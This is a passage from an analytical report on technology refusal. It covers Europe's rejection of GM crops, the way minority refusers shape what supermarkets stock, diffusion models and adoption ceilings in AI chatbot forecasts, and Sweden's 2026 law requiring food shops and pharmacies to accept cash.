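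The easiest Amish practice to copy is the boundary between work and home. John Wengerd, a 19-year-old chicken salesman, uses a chatbot for work but has no access to it at home. Any household could adopt the same rule, and its members would be limiters rather than non-users. With no congregation to answer to, they could drop the rule whenever it became inconvenient.

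## Genetically modified food in Europe

Unlike an Amish church's rules, which bind only its own members, the European refusal of genetically modified (GM) food also affected people who had no objection to it, because supermarkets removed GM ingredients for every customer and governments stopped farmers from planting GM crops. Nearly 30 years after the first approvals, European farmers grow almost no GM crops, though European livestock eat millions of tonnes of imported GM soya.

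A GM crop carries genes that scientists have inserted, usually from another species. Two types matter most here. Bt maize has a bacterial gene that makes the plant poisonous to certain caterpillars, including a pest called the corn borer. Herbicide-tolerant soya survives a weedkiller that would kill ordinary soya, so farmers can spray the whole field.

### From first approvals to national bans

GM food reached European shops without much trouble. Supermarkets sold purée made from GM tomatoes in 1996, and by 1998 the EU had authorised several GM crops for import or cultivation, according to a European Commission timeline (2008).

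Any EU government could delay the approval of a new genetically modified crop. Franks (1999) explains in *The status and prospects for genetically modified crops in Europe* that a company applied in one member state and got its licence if no other state objected. A single objection sent the application to a committee of national experts and, if they did not approve it, to the Council of Ministers. Even after the EU had approved Bt maize, Austria and Luxembourg banned it, and France, which had licensed it in November 1997, imposed a temporary ban in October 1998. That month, biotechnology companies agreed with the British government to hold back insect-resistant crops for three years and herbicide-tolerant ones for one.

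Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and other groups were campaigning against GM food at the time, and British shoppers were already wary after the BSE ("mad cow disease") crisis. In a survey that Franks cites, 74% of British consumers said their main concern was proper labelling. The British supermarket chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand food in 1998, and larger rivals followed in 1999.

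From 1998 to 2004 the EU approved no new GM products. This halt is called a "de facto" moratorium because no law imposed it. Approvals then resumed slowly. *Annual Agricultural Biotechnology Report* (Cohen, 2007) reports nine approvals since 1998 and more than 35 pending applications.

The EU first required labels on GM food in 1997. In 2004, it extended the requirement to products such as refined soya oil, even if they contained no modified DNA. The American Soybean Association, which represents growers who lost sales, complained that European consumers read the labels as health warnings. Manufacturers seem to have feared the same thing. Guerrero (2025), in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), writes that most food manufacturers in Spain dropped GM ingredients to avoid the label.

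Since 2015, EU member states have been able to ban the cultivation of a GM crop on their own territory even if the EU has approved it. The one GM maize that farmers may grow in the EU is banned in all or part of 19 countries, according to ISAAA, an organisation that promotes agricultural biotechnology. Nine countries did not opt out, but only Spain and Portugal grow it. National bans therefore don't fully explain why most member states grow none of this maize, since farmers in the other seven countries could legally plant it.

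### Few GM crops, but plenty of GM feed

Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops* gives 2024 figures for the four largest growers in the Americas. The EU figure below is for 2025 and is based on Guerrero's estimate that Spain has almost 70,000 hectares of genetically modified crops, about 95% of the EU total.

| Grower | GM crops, million hectares |
| --- | --- |
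| United States | 75.4 |
| Brazil | 67.9 |
| Argentina | 23.8 |
| Canada | 11.7 |
| European Union | about 0.07 |

The American area is roughly a thousand times the European one, and the gap is widening. The EU's area has fallen by about a third from the 112,000 hectares that ISAAA reported in 2020, while the world total reached a record 216 million hectares in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*.

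The USDA expects the EU to import 19.5 million tonnes of soybean meal in 2025/26, according to eFeedLink's *EU to receive nearly 20 million tonnes of soybean meal in 2025/26* (2026). Most of it feeds animals, and most of it is probably GM. *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual* (Henard, Rehder and Williams, 2012) reported that nearly all of the EU's soy imports came from GM varieties. In Spain, non-GM meal now makes up barely 2% of soybean meal sales, according to Guerrero.

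Rehder (2018), in *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual*, found that Germany grew no commercial GM crops and sold practically no food with a GM label, yet its livestock farmers were major buyers of GM soya. EU law requires a label on GM feed but not on meat, milk or eggs from the animals that ate it. German shoppers can therefore avoid GM food on principle and still depend on GM crops grown in Brazil for their pork.

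### What forecasters expected

Some forecasts proved wrong within a year. In 1997 the British agriculture ministry wrote that herbicide-tolerant crops would probably be commercially available in 1998, but that year companies agreed to delay their introduction. France expected its farmers to sow 15,000 hectares of Bt maize for the 1998 harvest, but they sowed about 1,000. Franks attributes the shortfall mainly to uncertainty over the labelling rules.

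*Global Status of Transgenic Crops in 1997* (James, 1997) predicted rapid growth worldwide and "the advent of commercial transgenic crops in Europe". James chaired the International Service for the Acquisition of Agri-biotech Applications (ISAAA), so optimism was to be expected, but he was right about worldwide growth. The global area of GM crops has grown about seventeenfold from the 12.8 million hectares he recorded for 1997. Commercial GM crops also arrived in Europe but hardly spread beyond Spain.

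More than 1,750 experts in Germany, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain and Greece took part in a larger survey on the future of biotechnology in food. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see the group's results and then answer again. CORDIS's *Future Impacts of Biotechnology on Agriculture, Food Production and Food Processing* reports that the experts expected fairly broad use in the food industry by the end of the following decade, including enzymes from engineered microbes and beer from engineered yeast. The beer has not become an ordinary product in Europe, but Guerrero describes microbial biotechnology as widely used in Spanish food production and known to few people. Enzymes that only help with processing need no GM label, so shoppers had little opportunity to refuse them.

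The Delphi survey also contained a warning, because its German experts disagreed about the new enzymes. Those from industry and research mostly welcomed them, while most of those representing farmers, consumers and critics were sceptical or opposed. The forecasters had good technical reasons for optimism, since Europe had been a leader in GM crop research until the 1990s, but they were much worse at predicting what shops and ministries would do.

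### Why a minority can be enough

A small group of shoppers can decide what everyone buys if they refuse a product firmly and the other shoppers don't mind going without it. Suppose a supermarket sells a million packets of own-brand biscuits a year and makes 40 cents on each. Using GM soya would save it one cent a packet. Five percent of customers will not buy biscuits with a GM label, and the rest will buy either kind. Selling both versions would cost €30,000 for separate storage, packaging and shelf space.

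| Choice | Saved on ingredients | Profit lost with refusers | Cost of two versions | Change in profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-GM only | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| GM only | €9,500 | €20,000 | €0 | −€10,500 |
| Both | €9,500 | €0 | €30,000 | −€20,500 |

The supermarket does best by selling only non-GM biscuits, even though 95% of its customers do not care. With these numbers, refusers need to make up only about 2.4% of customers for non-GM biscuits to be a better choice for the supermarket than GM ones. That share would be even lower if refusers also did the rest of their weekly shopping elsewhere.

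The calculation is different for meat. ENGA (2025), a trade association for the non-GM food industry, reports that non-GM soybean meal cost €100 to €140 a tonne more than conventional meal in the first three quarters of 2025. If a kilogram of chicken takes half a kilogram of meal, non-GM feed adds five to seven cents to its cost. Without a label showing that the chicken was raised on GM feed, a supermarket can save this money without losing customers. Producers who pay for non-GM feed need a way to advertise it, such as the voluntary "GM-free" labels now common in some countries.

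Spain provides some evidence for this mechanism. Guerrero describes Spanish consumers as fairly relaxed about GM food and more worried about pesticide residues, yet manufacturers there removed GM ingredients. Some of them may have used one recipe for the whole EU, in which case the preferences of shoppers in stricter countries determined what was sold in Spain.

Opponents of GM food may have been a majority in some places. American officials describe European attitudes to GM products as mostly negative in *USDA* (2021), an extract published by the Genetic Literacy Project, an advocacy site. The biscuit example shows only that opponents did not have to be a majority. Politicians faced a similar imbalance, since some voters cared a great deal about keeping GM crops out and few would have changed their vote to get cheaper maize.

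### Costs and justifications

Critics argue that Europe gave up real benefits to avoid a danger nobody had demonstrated. Scientific academies that have reviewed the evidence generally conclude that approved GM foods are as safe to eat as conventional ones. The EU's food safety authority has reached similar conclusions about individual products. In October 2025 it found no toxicity or allergy concerns about the new proteins in one insect-resistant soybean (ISAAA, *EFSA GMO Panel Releases Scientific Assessment of GM Soybean MON 94637*, 2025).

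Genetically modified crops brought considerable benefits elsewhere. James reported that Bt maize raised American yields by 9% in 1996 and 1997, and that 70% of the Bt cotton planted in 1996 needed no insecticide against the pests it targeted. European research suffered as well. Guerrero finds that Spain has very few field trials because companies and public institutes see little prospect of bringing a new crop to market. American maize exports to Spain also collapsed from 1998, when US farmers began growing varieties that the EU had not approved.

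Many of these figures come from interested parties, since ISAAA promotes GM crops and the USDA represents a country that exports them. The evidence on food safety does not depend on either. Europe's livestock have been fed GM soya for decades, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that it is dangerous.

Defenders of the refusal reply that many of the objections were about corporate control of farming and the risk to organic growers. Franks describes contracts that stopped farmers from saving seed, and cites an estimate that ten companies controlled about 90% of the world market for crop protection. Monsanto sold both a weedkiller and the crops that tolerated it. Organic farmers feared losing their certification if GM pollen reached their fields, and the OECD had acknowledged in 1993 that some cross-pollination was unavoidable for many crops.

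Friends of the Earth Europe (2007) reported that American long-grain rice contaminated with GM material had been found in 17 EU countries. It also noted that even in the United States, where regulators had approved 70 GM products, farmers grew only two traits on any significant scale. Europe's refusal of GM food can hardly be the main reason for such limited use in the United States.

Cohen, writing for the USDA, observed that few of the contested issues in Europe concerned human health or environmental safety. He considered the debate highly politicised, but many opponents of genetically modified food could agree with his observation. Toxicology cannot settle questions such as who should control seed or whether shoppers have a right to know how their food was grown.

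The cost to farmers is difficult to estimate. In Spain, Bt maize is worth planting mainly where the corn borer is common, and some growers prefer conventional maize because it sells for more. Bt maize alone would therefore probably not have transformed European farming. The larger loss may come from crops that never reached European farmers, such as herbicide-tolerant sugar beet and rapeseed, but nobody can say with much confidence how widely farmers would have planted them.

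### New rules for gene-edited plants

Newer techniques can edit a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made this way still fell under GM law. The European Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and the European Parliament and the Council adopted them on 17 June 2026. They apply from 17 July 2028.

The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* explains that the law creates two categories of plants. Category 1 covers plants whose genetic changes could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Once regulators verify this, the law treats them as ordinary plants and requires a label on the seed but not on the food. Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes, which must still meet the GM requirements for risk assessment, authorisation, tracing and labelling. Organic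 farmers may not use plants from either category. Plants with genes from unrelated species stay under the old law.

Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticide cannot enter category 1, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). The two traits that dominated the original dispute therefore remain under the strict rules.

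For other gene-edited food, the new law removes the label that made refusal effective. Customers who object to gene-edited wheat will not be able to tell whether a loaf contains it unless they buy organic, so a supermarket will lose few sales by stocking such bread. ARGE Gentechnik-frei, speaking for Austria's GM-free food sector, objects in *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026) that the law sacrifices labelling, traceability and consumer choice.

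Slovakia and a group that includes German organic plant breeders have challenged the law in the EU courts, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Slovakia joined the challenge even though it is one of the nine countries that did not opt out of GM cultivation in 2015. If the challenges fail, gene-edited food could spread much as GM feed did.

### Gatekeepers in AI markets

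People who object to AI have the most influence where one person chooses for many others, as a supermarket buyer does. Publishing has such gatekeepers. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily closed to submissions in February 2023 after a flood of machine-written stories, and it refuses work written with AI. Art directors who blacklist illustrators for using AI have similar power. But authors can bypass these gatekeepers through Amazon's self-publishing service, which accepts AI-written books. Since 2023, Amazon has required authors to tell it about AI-generated text, but it doesn't require them to tell readers.

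Valve, which runs Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, could keep AI out of much of the games market. In January 2024 it decided instead to accept most games made with AI, as long as developers disclosed its use, and to show customers much of what they disclosed. Whether this disclosure has the same effect as a GM label depends on how many players refuse to buy such games.

Schools are weaker gatekeepers because they cannot control what pupils use elsewhere. When New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks in January 2023, pupils could still use it at home. The schools dropped the ban that May.

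Chatbots have no comparable gatekeeper, since anyone can open one directly. When AI is built into another product, the company that decides whether all users get it often sells the AI as well. A company that puts AI summaries above its search results also saves money by offering one version instead of two, but in this case people who would rather not use AI get the version that includes it.

AI can also save a business far more than GM soya would save a biscuit maker. Suppose a publisher earns €2 on each copy of a picture book and would earn €2.50 if AI made the illustrations. Paying an illustrator would be more profitable only if more than 20% of buyers refused the AI version, compared with 2.4% for the biscuit maker. Those buyers would also have to know which books used AI, and no test can reliably identify every AI-made picture the way laboratories can test a shipment of soya for inserted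 genes.

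## Forecasting AI adoption when some people may never adopt

Forecasts of AI adoption can go wrong if many people keep refusing the technology, as happened with forecasts for GM crops in Europe. Forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve to past figures and extend it, which requires them to choose or estimate a ceiling, the largest share of people who will ever adopt. The ceiling hardly affects the forecast for next year, but it can change the forecast for 2030 by 20 percentage points or more, and it is hard to estimate from past figures.

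### The logistic and Bass models

The logistic model is the simplest S-shaped curve in common use:

growth per year = k × A × (1 − A/M)

Here A is the share of the population that uses the technology, M is the adoption ceiling, and k sets the speed. When A is small, the bracket is close to 1, so use grows by a constant percentage. As A nears M, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The number of users rises fastest when A is half of M.

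In this model people adopt only because others already have, so nobody could ever go first. Frank Bass solved that problem in 1969 with a model that marketing researchers still use, and Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey its many later versions. Written in shares of the population, it is:

growth per year = (p + q × A/M) × (M − A)

M − A is the share of people who will adopt but have not yet. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which they adopt without influence from users, for example after seeing an advertisement. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how strongly existing users influence them. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic model, and q equals k.

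In both models, the speed of adoption is separate from its ceiling. With p at 0.01 and q at 0.5, growth in the Bass model peaks after about 7.7 years, whether the ceiling is 50% or 100%. A technology that half the population will never use can therefore take off as quickly as one that everybody will use.

### Where permanent non-users enter

Forecasters usually account for permanent non-users by lowering the adoption ceiling, M. If 35% of adults will never use AI, M is 65%. This assumes that the 35% have no effect on whether other people adopt.

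People who never adopt AI are still other people's friends and colleagues, and their presence can slow imitation. Suppose a person's decision to adopt depends on the share of everyone they know who uses AI, counting those who never will. The term A/M in the Bass model then becomes A, which multiplies the strength of imitation by M. If the ceiling M is 65%, imitation is 35% weaker than it would be if the same person knew only users and future users.

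Refusers can also talk others out of adopting, which marketing researchers call negative word of mouth, and this can lower the ceiling on adoption. Suppose 49% of adults use chatbots, 16% have firmly refused (roughly the share estimated earlier for the United States), and the remaining 35% could be persuaded by either side. If refusers persuade nobody, all the undecided eventually adopt and use reaches 84%. If refusers are as persuasive as users, the undecided split in the same proportion as current users and refusers, and use stops at 75%. If refusers are half as persuasive, it stops at about 80%.

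The effect is probably relatively weak for chatbots in general, because most deliberate non-users are uninterested and so seldom campaign. It is probably stronger among illustrators, because those who refuse AI are outspoken and well connected, and newcomers to the trade hear from them early.

Use can also level off below 100% even if no one refuses permanently, because people may keep stopping. Langrené and colleagues describe a version of the Bass model, studied by Guarnera and Sebastiani, in which a fixed fraction of users stops each year. Use levels off when as many people stop as start. If q is 0.5, p is close to zero and 10% of users stop each year, that happens at 80% of the population, even though everyone remains willing to try again. A forecaster looking only at total use would see the same plateau if 20% had refused permanently.

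### Two ceilings fitted to the same figures

Two surveys of American adults show how much adoption forecasts depend on the ceiling, the share of people who will ever adopt. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,410 adults on 12–18 August 2024 and found that 33% had used a chatbot. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure of 49% for 17–23 February 2026.

In the logistic model, the ratio of users to people who have yet to adopt grows by the same factor every year. With a ceiling of 100%, that ratio was 33 to 67 in 2024 and 49 to 51 in 2026, so it grew by a factor of about 1.56 a year (k = 0.45). After another year, it would be 1.5, or 60 users for every 40 non-users.

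If adoption can't exceed 65% of people, the ratio of adopters to those who have yet to adopt rose from 33:32 to 49:16. The ratio roughly doubled each year (k = 0.73), but far fewer people are left to adopt.

| Date | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 65% | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2027 | 60% | 56% | 4 points |
| February 2028 | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| February 2029 | 79% | 63% | 16 points |
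| February 2030 | 85% | 64% | 21 points |

Both curves pass exactly through the two survey figures, as would a curve with any other ceiling above 49%. Next year's survey may not show which ceiling is right either. The 49% figure has a margin of error of 1.6 points, and shifting it by that much in either direction gives 2027 forecasts of 57% to 63% with the higher ceiling and 54% to 58% with the lower one, so a result of 57% or 58% would fit both.

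Hardly anyone used chatbots before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so the launch provides another data point, with usage near zero. For usage to reach 33% by August 2024, about 21% of the remaining non-users had to start each year. Over the next 18 months, the rate was only about 17% a year. If people adopt mainly by imitation, the rate should have risen as users became more common.

Adoption may slow because a growing proportion of the remaining non-users will never adopt, or because the keenest people adopted first and the rest are taking longer. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* reports that differences in keenness within a population can shift a Bass model's estimates in either direction, depending on how they skew the adoption curve.

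The difference between the two rates may also be due to Pew changing its wording between the two surveys. If the 2024 figure included three percentage points of people who had already stopped, the true figure was 30%, and both rates are about 19% a year.

### Why early adoption reveals so little about the ceiling

More frequent surveys would help, but only up to a point. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) proved that N, the number of people who will eventually adopt, is hard to estimate even when it is the only unknown. The proof assumes a forecaster who sees the exact moment of every adoption, knows that the Bass model is correct, and knows how strong imitation is.

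They showed that after n adoptions, the squared error of any unbiased estimate (one that is neither too high nor too low on average), measured relative to N, is on average at least of the order of N²/n³. This error can be small only if n is larger than N to the power 2/3.

The number of people who will eventually adopt AI is hard to estimate from early data because this ceiling barely slows growth at first. If the ceiling is N people, then after n adoptions growth has slowed by a fraction of about n/N. But people adopt at random moments, so a forecaster can measure the growth rate only to within a fraction of about 1/√n. The slowdown becomes visible once n/N is larger than 1/√n, which happens when n passes N to the power 2/3.

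If a million people will eventually adopt, a reliable estimate isn't possible until there have been 10,000 adoptions, or 1% of the total. When imitation drives adoption, reaching that threshold takes about two-thirds of the time from the first user to peak growth, because each tenfold increase in users takes about as long as the one before. Getting from one user to 10,000 takes four tenfold increases, and growth peaks at around half a million users, close to the end of the sixth.

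The threshold comes earlier if many people adopt without being influenced by users. The threshold is also a minimum, and real forecasts often do worse. Baek and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon products, using reviews as a proxy for purchases, and the errors stayed above the theoretical minimum and shrank at about the predicted rate. They also fitted the equivalent model for epidemics to American flu seasons. About half of the forecasts of the peak's size were wrong by more than 50% two-thirds of the way to the peak, and around 40% still were when the peak arrived.

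American chatbot use has probably passed the two-thirds mark. Growth peaked in mid-2024 if the ceiling is 65%, and in spring 2026 if it is 100%. So the theorem no longer rules out a good estimate, but it assumes complete records, which nobody has. Pew's longest comparable series covers only ChatGPT, and Gottfried and colleagues give four figures: 18% in July 2023, 23% in early 2024, 34% in early 2025 and 44% in February 2026.

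A logistic curve with a ceiling of 60% passes within half a point of all four figures, and one with a ceiling of 100% passes within one point. By early 2030, the first curve reaches 59% and the second 85%. The curve with the lower ceiling fits slightly better, but the change in wording probably made the last figure a little low, which favours that curve.

Estimates of the adoption ceiling tend to be too low. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, noticed that published estimates were often close to the level adoption had reached when the data ended. In their analysis of twelve innovations, every 10% rise in observed adoption came with a rise of about 5% in the estimated ceiling. The estimated ceiling also rose with observed adoption in simulations where the Bass model was exactly right. In realistic marketing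 conditions, estimates could be 20% too low for the ceiling and 30% too high for the strength of imitation.

A fitted curve that levels off at 60% is therefore poor evidence that 40% of people are refusers. Adding a refusal term to the model is unlikely to fix this. When Van den Bulte and Lilien tried more flexible models on six innovations, the estimates drifted more because there was even less data for each unknown.

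### What outside information can add

The ceiling is the main thing a forecaster needs to learn from another source. When Baek and colleagues gave the flu model the correct N, almost 90% of its forecasts at the two-thirds mark came within 50% of the true peak, compared with about half before. The journal version of *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* also calculates how large a blood antibody survey must be to improve epidemic forecasts. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a survey of non-users.

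In such surveys, about 34% of American adults do not use chatbots and think it unlikely that they will within a year. If none of them ever start, the ceiling on adoption is about 66%, nearly the same as in the lower curve above. But among Americans who said they would never go online, most of those who lived long enough eventually did. If half of the 34% eventually use chatbots, the ceiling is 83%, and the curve gives 59% adoption in early 2027 and 76% in early 2030. This seems a more sensible central forecast than the other two, although the assumption that half will start is based on one earlier technology.

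Groups that are further along in adoption can also help forecasters estimate the ceiling. For COVID-19, Baek and colleagues estimated N in the parts of the United States where infections had already peaked, then applied those estimates to similar places where they had not. Forecasters could do the same for chatbots using American adults under 30, 66% of whom already use one. If their use stalled at around 70% over the next few surveys, a ceiling of 90% for the whole population would be hard to believe. But even if it rose to 90%, use among older groups could still level off well below that.

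Records of earlier products are less useful. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of marketing lecture notes, gives an average ceiling of 52% in developed countries, which would mean that chatbot adoption has little room left to grow, but that average mixes very different products. The notes also put the average q between 0.38 and 0.53. The curve with the 100% ceiling falls in that range, at 0.45, while the one with the 65% ceiling needs 0.73. This is weak evidence for a high ceiling, because chatbots have spread unusually fast, so a high q would not be surprising.

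### Published forecasts and their ceilings

Few published forecasts of AI adoption state a ceiling, and those that do apply it to something other than people. Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects AI's effect on the American economy. In *After the ChatGPT Moment*, the research group Epoch AI fits a curve to the share of businesses that pay for AI. In *GenAI platform growth slows as search, shopping, and at-work uses dominate*, the market research company EMARKETER forecasts the number of Americans who use generative AI each month. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports what senior executives expect of their own firms.

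| Forecast | What it counts | Prediction | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arnon | Tasks | Nearly full adoption within 15 years | The 23% of tasks exposed to AI that are worth automating |
| Epoch AI | US businesses paying for AI | About 80% by 2028 | Not stated |
| EMARKETER | Americans using generative AI monthly | 152.9 million in 2026, 164.9 million in 2027, 189.3 million in 2030 | Not stated |
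| Executives | Firms using any AI | A net 4% of firms start within three years | Not stated |

#### Penn Wharton

Arnon combined the adoption curves of personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing, and extended the common pattern to 35 years after launch. All four were great successes, and a forecaster who studies only successes will tend to conclude that nearly everyone adopts in the end. Epoch AI's comparison of AI with household technologies has the same problem, because its analysis of adoption speed left out technologies that had not reached 70% of homes. Epoch AI acknowledged this bias.

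So far, though, adoption at work has been faster than the historical pattern. The earlier technologies had reached 40 to 50% of workers by the end of their first decade. In February 2026, little more than three years after ChatGPT's launch, 38% of employed Americans told Gottfried and colleagues that they used chatbots for tasks at work. Adoption could still level off at a low ceiling.

#### Epoch AI's curve for businesses

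Epoch AI used figures from Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and can see which of its customers pay for AI. In mid-2025, after adjustment for the mix of industries, the share was approaching 40%. A logistic curve with a 100% ceiling that runs from there to 80% at some point in 2028 would pass through 56 to 62% in September 2026. The actual figure was 55.9%, according to Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*. The forecast is on course if "by 2028" means the end of that year, and a little behind otherwise. (Ramp's own index does not use Epoch AI's industry weights, and Ramp changed its method in the meantime, so the comparison is rough.)

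Business AI adoption has grown unevenly. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported no growth in November 2025, when adoption was 45%. It reached 50.4% by March 2026, according to Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026), and 56% in July, according to TechInformed, then stayed level until September. Because growth resumed within four months of the November pause, the latest pause is weak evidence that adoption has reached a ceiling.

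A bigger problem is that the 80% refers only to Ramp's customers, who may be unusually early adopters, as Epoch AI warns. The Ramp report that gave 50.4% in March also cited a US government estimate of 18.9%. At the other extreme, Benaich cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organizations regularly used AI, but more than a third of them worked for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue. A forecast for Ramp's customers does not necessarily apply to the corner shops and small builders that Ramp does not serve.

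#### EMARKETER's count of users

A logistic curve through EMARKETER's three figures levels off at about 209 million people, or 61% of the current population, including children. EMARKETER also expects the number of monthly users to grow by only 8% in 2027, whereas chatbot use grows by 15% on the 65% curve above and by 22% on the 100% curve.

The forecast's starting figure looks plausible. If 49% of America's roughly 270 million adults use chatbots, that is about 130 million people, and teenagers and users of other AI tools could account for the remaining 20 million or so. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab put use at 62% in May 2026. If that applies to adults of all ages, there were already about 167 million users, more than EMARKETER expects in 2027. If it applies only to people aged 18 to 64, the two sources roughly agree. The next round of surveys should show whether the forecast is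 already out of date.

#### What executives expect

The executives gave the most cautious forecast. In mid-2026 they expected a net 4% of firms to move from using no AI to using some over the next three years. A net 4% could mean that 10% of firms start using AI and 6% stop. The question also covers every kind of AI, including robotics and older data-processing methods, so many firms may already have been using some AI and could not count as new adopters.

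Even so, the share of Ramp's customers paying for AI rose by 11 percentage points in the ten months to September 2026. Ramp's customers differ from the executives' firms, and part of the rise may come from Ramp's change of method, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the executives are underestimating growth. The executives' answers, like non-users' stated intentions, are probably a better guide to the coming year than to 2029.

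### Headcount and economic output

A forecast of how many people will use AI does not show how much AI will change the economy, because many non-users do no paid work. In February 2026, 59% of American adults had a paid job, and 40% of those workers did not use chatbots, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Working non-users were therefore about 24% of all adults. Another 27% of adults were non-users who were retired, disabled or otherwise without a job. More than half of non-users therefore had no job in which adopting AI could have raised their output.

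The effect of non-use on national productivity also depends on which jobs the remaining non-users hold. Arnon estimates that AI could automate about 76% of the tasks in office and administrative jobs but only 9% in construction. An insurance clerk who refuses to use AI may therefore make some difference to productivity, while a roofer who never uses it makes almost none.

Users differ just as much in how heavily they use AI. In the same Pew survey, a third of chatbot users opened one at least several times a day, and almost another third did so less than several times a week. Among businesses, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reports that the top 1% of firms by AI spending pay about $7,450 per employee each month, while the median firm pays $11.38. If a median firm gave up AI, a top firm of the same size could offset the lost spending by raising its own by less than 0.2%.

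Spending can therefore grow without any new adopters. Kharazian (2026) found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that business spending on AI rose by 1.65% in October 2026 to a new peak, a month after a summer of flat adoption. Ramp now focuses on spending per employee rather than the number of adopters because, it says, the share of businesses using AI is "rapidly approaching 100%". That claim is hard to reconcile with an index of 56%, unless many firms use only free tools or let employees use their own accounts.

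Arnon's projection can be used to compare the effect of refusal with other uncertainties. It multiplies the share of the economy that AI could affect (40%) by the share of tasks in that part of the economy that are worth automating (23%), the cost savings on each task, and the rate of adoption. The result is an economy 1.5% larger by 2035 than it would be without AI. If workers somehow kept AI out of 35% of the affected work permanently, the gain would fall to about 1.0%. If 46% of the tasks were worth automating instead of 23%, the gain would rise to about 3%.

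What AI can profitably do is thus the larger uncertainty of the two, and the assumed figures may well be too low. Arnon took the initial cost savings of 25% from studies of older tools such as ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and today's systems can do far more. The projection allows for savings to rise to 40%, but over several decades.

Individual workers are also unlikely to be able to keep AI out of a third of the affected work. If an accounts clerk won't use AI to process invoices, her employer can move the work to another employee, buy software that does it automatically, or hire a supplier that uses AI. Surveys would still count the clerk as a non-user, even though AI now processes the invoices. This is why Arnon can count tasks without considering workers' preferences.

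Employers seem to be using this power less than one might expect. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) examines when Ramp's customers use AI. Use drops sharply at weekends, and Sunday's share of the week's total fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. If software agents were working around the clock without supervision, use would be spread fairly evenly over the week. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

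The weekly pattern is suggestive, but an automated invoice system would also be busiest on weekdays, because that is when invoices arrive. If Kharazian is right, employees' willingness to use AI still affects how much work AI does. That effect will shrink as employers hand whole tasks to AI. The number of people who decline to use AI could then stay the same while the amount of work done without it falls.

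## Cash in Sweden and the cost of keeping an old system running

People who keep using an older method, such as cash, after most others have moved on can help preserve it as a backup for everyone. A banknote works without power or an internet connection, but cash machines, security vans and counting centres cost money even when few people use them. Sweden let cash use decline for years, then passed a law in 2026 requiring food shops and pharmacies to accept it. Neither cash nor cards had held up well during the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025.

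### The decline of Swedish cash

Fifteen years ago, 40% of Swedes paid cash for their latest purchase in a shop. The share was 10% in 2023 and 5% in 2025, according to *Payments Report 2026* (2026) from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. It is 8% in Denmark and 2% in Norway. In the euro area, cash remains the most common way to pay in shops. Swedes mostly pay by card in shops and use Swish, a phone app, to send each other money.

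Many Swedes want cash to remain available even though they rarely use it. Seven in ten say they could manage without it, but almost half dislike its decline, up from 36% in 2022. The Riksbank thinks Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine may have made people more aware of the risk of a crisis.

Cash services have shrunk as cash use has fallen. According to the Swedish government's bill *Åtgärder för att stärka kontanternas funktionssätt* ("Measures to strengthen the functioning of cash", 2026), the number of places to withdraw cash fell by about 20% between 2020 and 2025, to 3,373. The number of bank counters that take cash deposits fell by about 85% between 2017 and 2024. The six largest banks must by law provide cash services, but none does so at its own branches. They rely on Bankomat, a cash-machine company they partly own. Businesses depend almost entirely on one security firm, Loomis,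 to collect their takings and supply change.

A third of the small businesses the Riksbank surveyed in 2025 did not accept cash, and about half of those had stopped within the past five years. The most common reason they gave was the security risk, followed by the time it takes to handle cash and the difficulty of depositing it. About one in three people who had wanted to pay cash in a shop had been refused. These refusals were generally legal because, as the Riksbank explains in *Can shops refuse to accept cash?*, Swedish businesses can usually choose which payments to take.

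### A law for food shops and pharmacies

Swedish officials now defend cash largely as preparation for a crisis. Payment Expert (2025) reported that Erik Thedéen, the Riksbank's governor, cited cyberattacks and the power cuts in southern Europe when he called for people to be able to buy food and medicine with cash. The Riksbank advises households to keep about SEK 1,000 (roughly €90) per adult at home, enough for a week's essentials. It also encourages people to spend cash regularly in normal times to keep the system running.

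A government inquiry proposed in December 2024 that people should be able to pay cash for food, medicine and public charges such as healthcare and passport fees. The narrower law that followed, *Lag om skyldighet för livsmedelsbutiker och apotek att ta emot kontant betalning* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), requires food shops and pharmacies with staffed tills to accept cash from 1 July 2026. They must accept cash payments of up to about SEK 5,900, a tenth of the "price base amount", an index-linked sum used in Swedish law. A shop is exempt if taking cash would make it unsafe or too expensive to stay open, and it may refuse cash for a particular sale for an acceptable reason, such as a full till.

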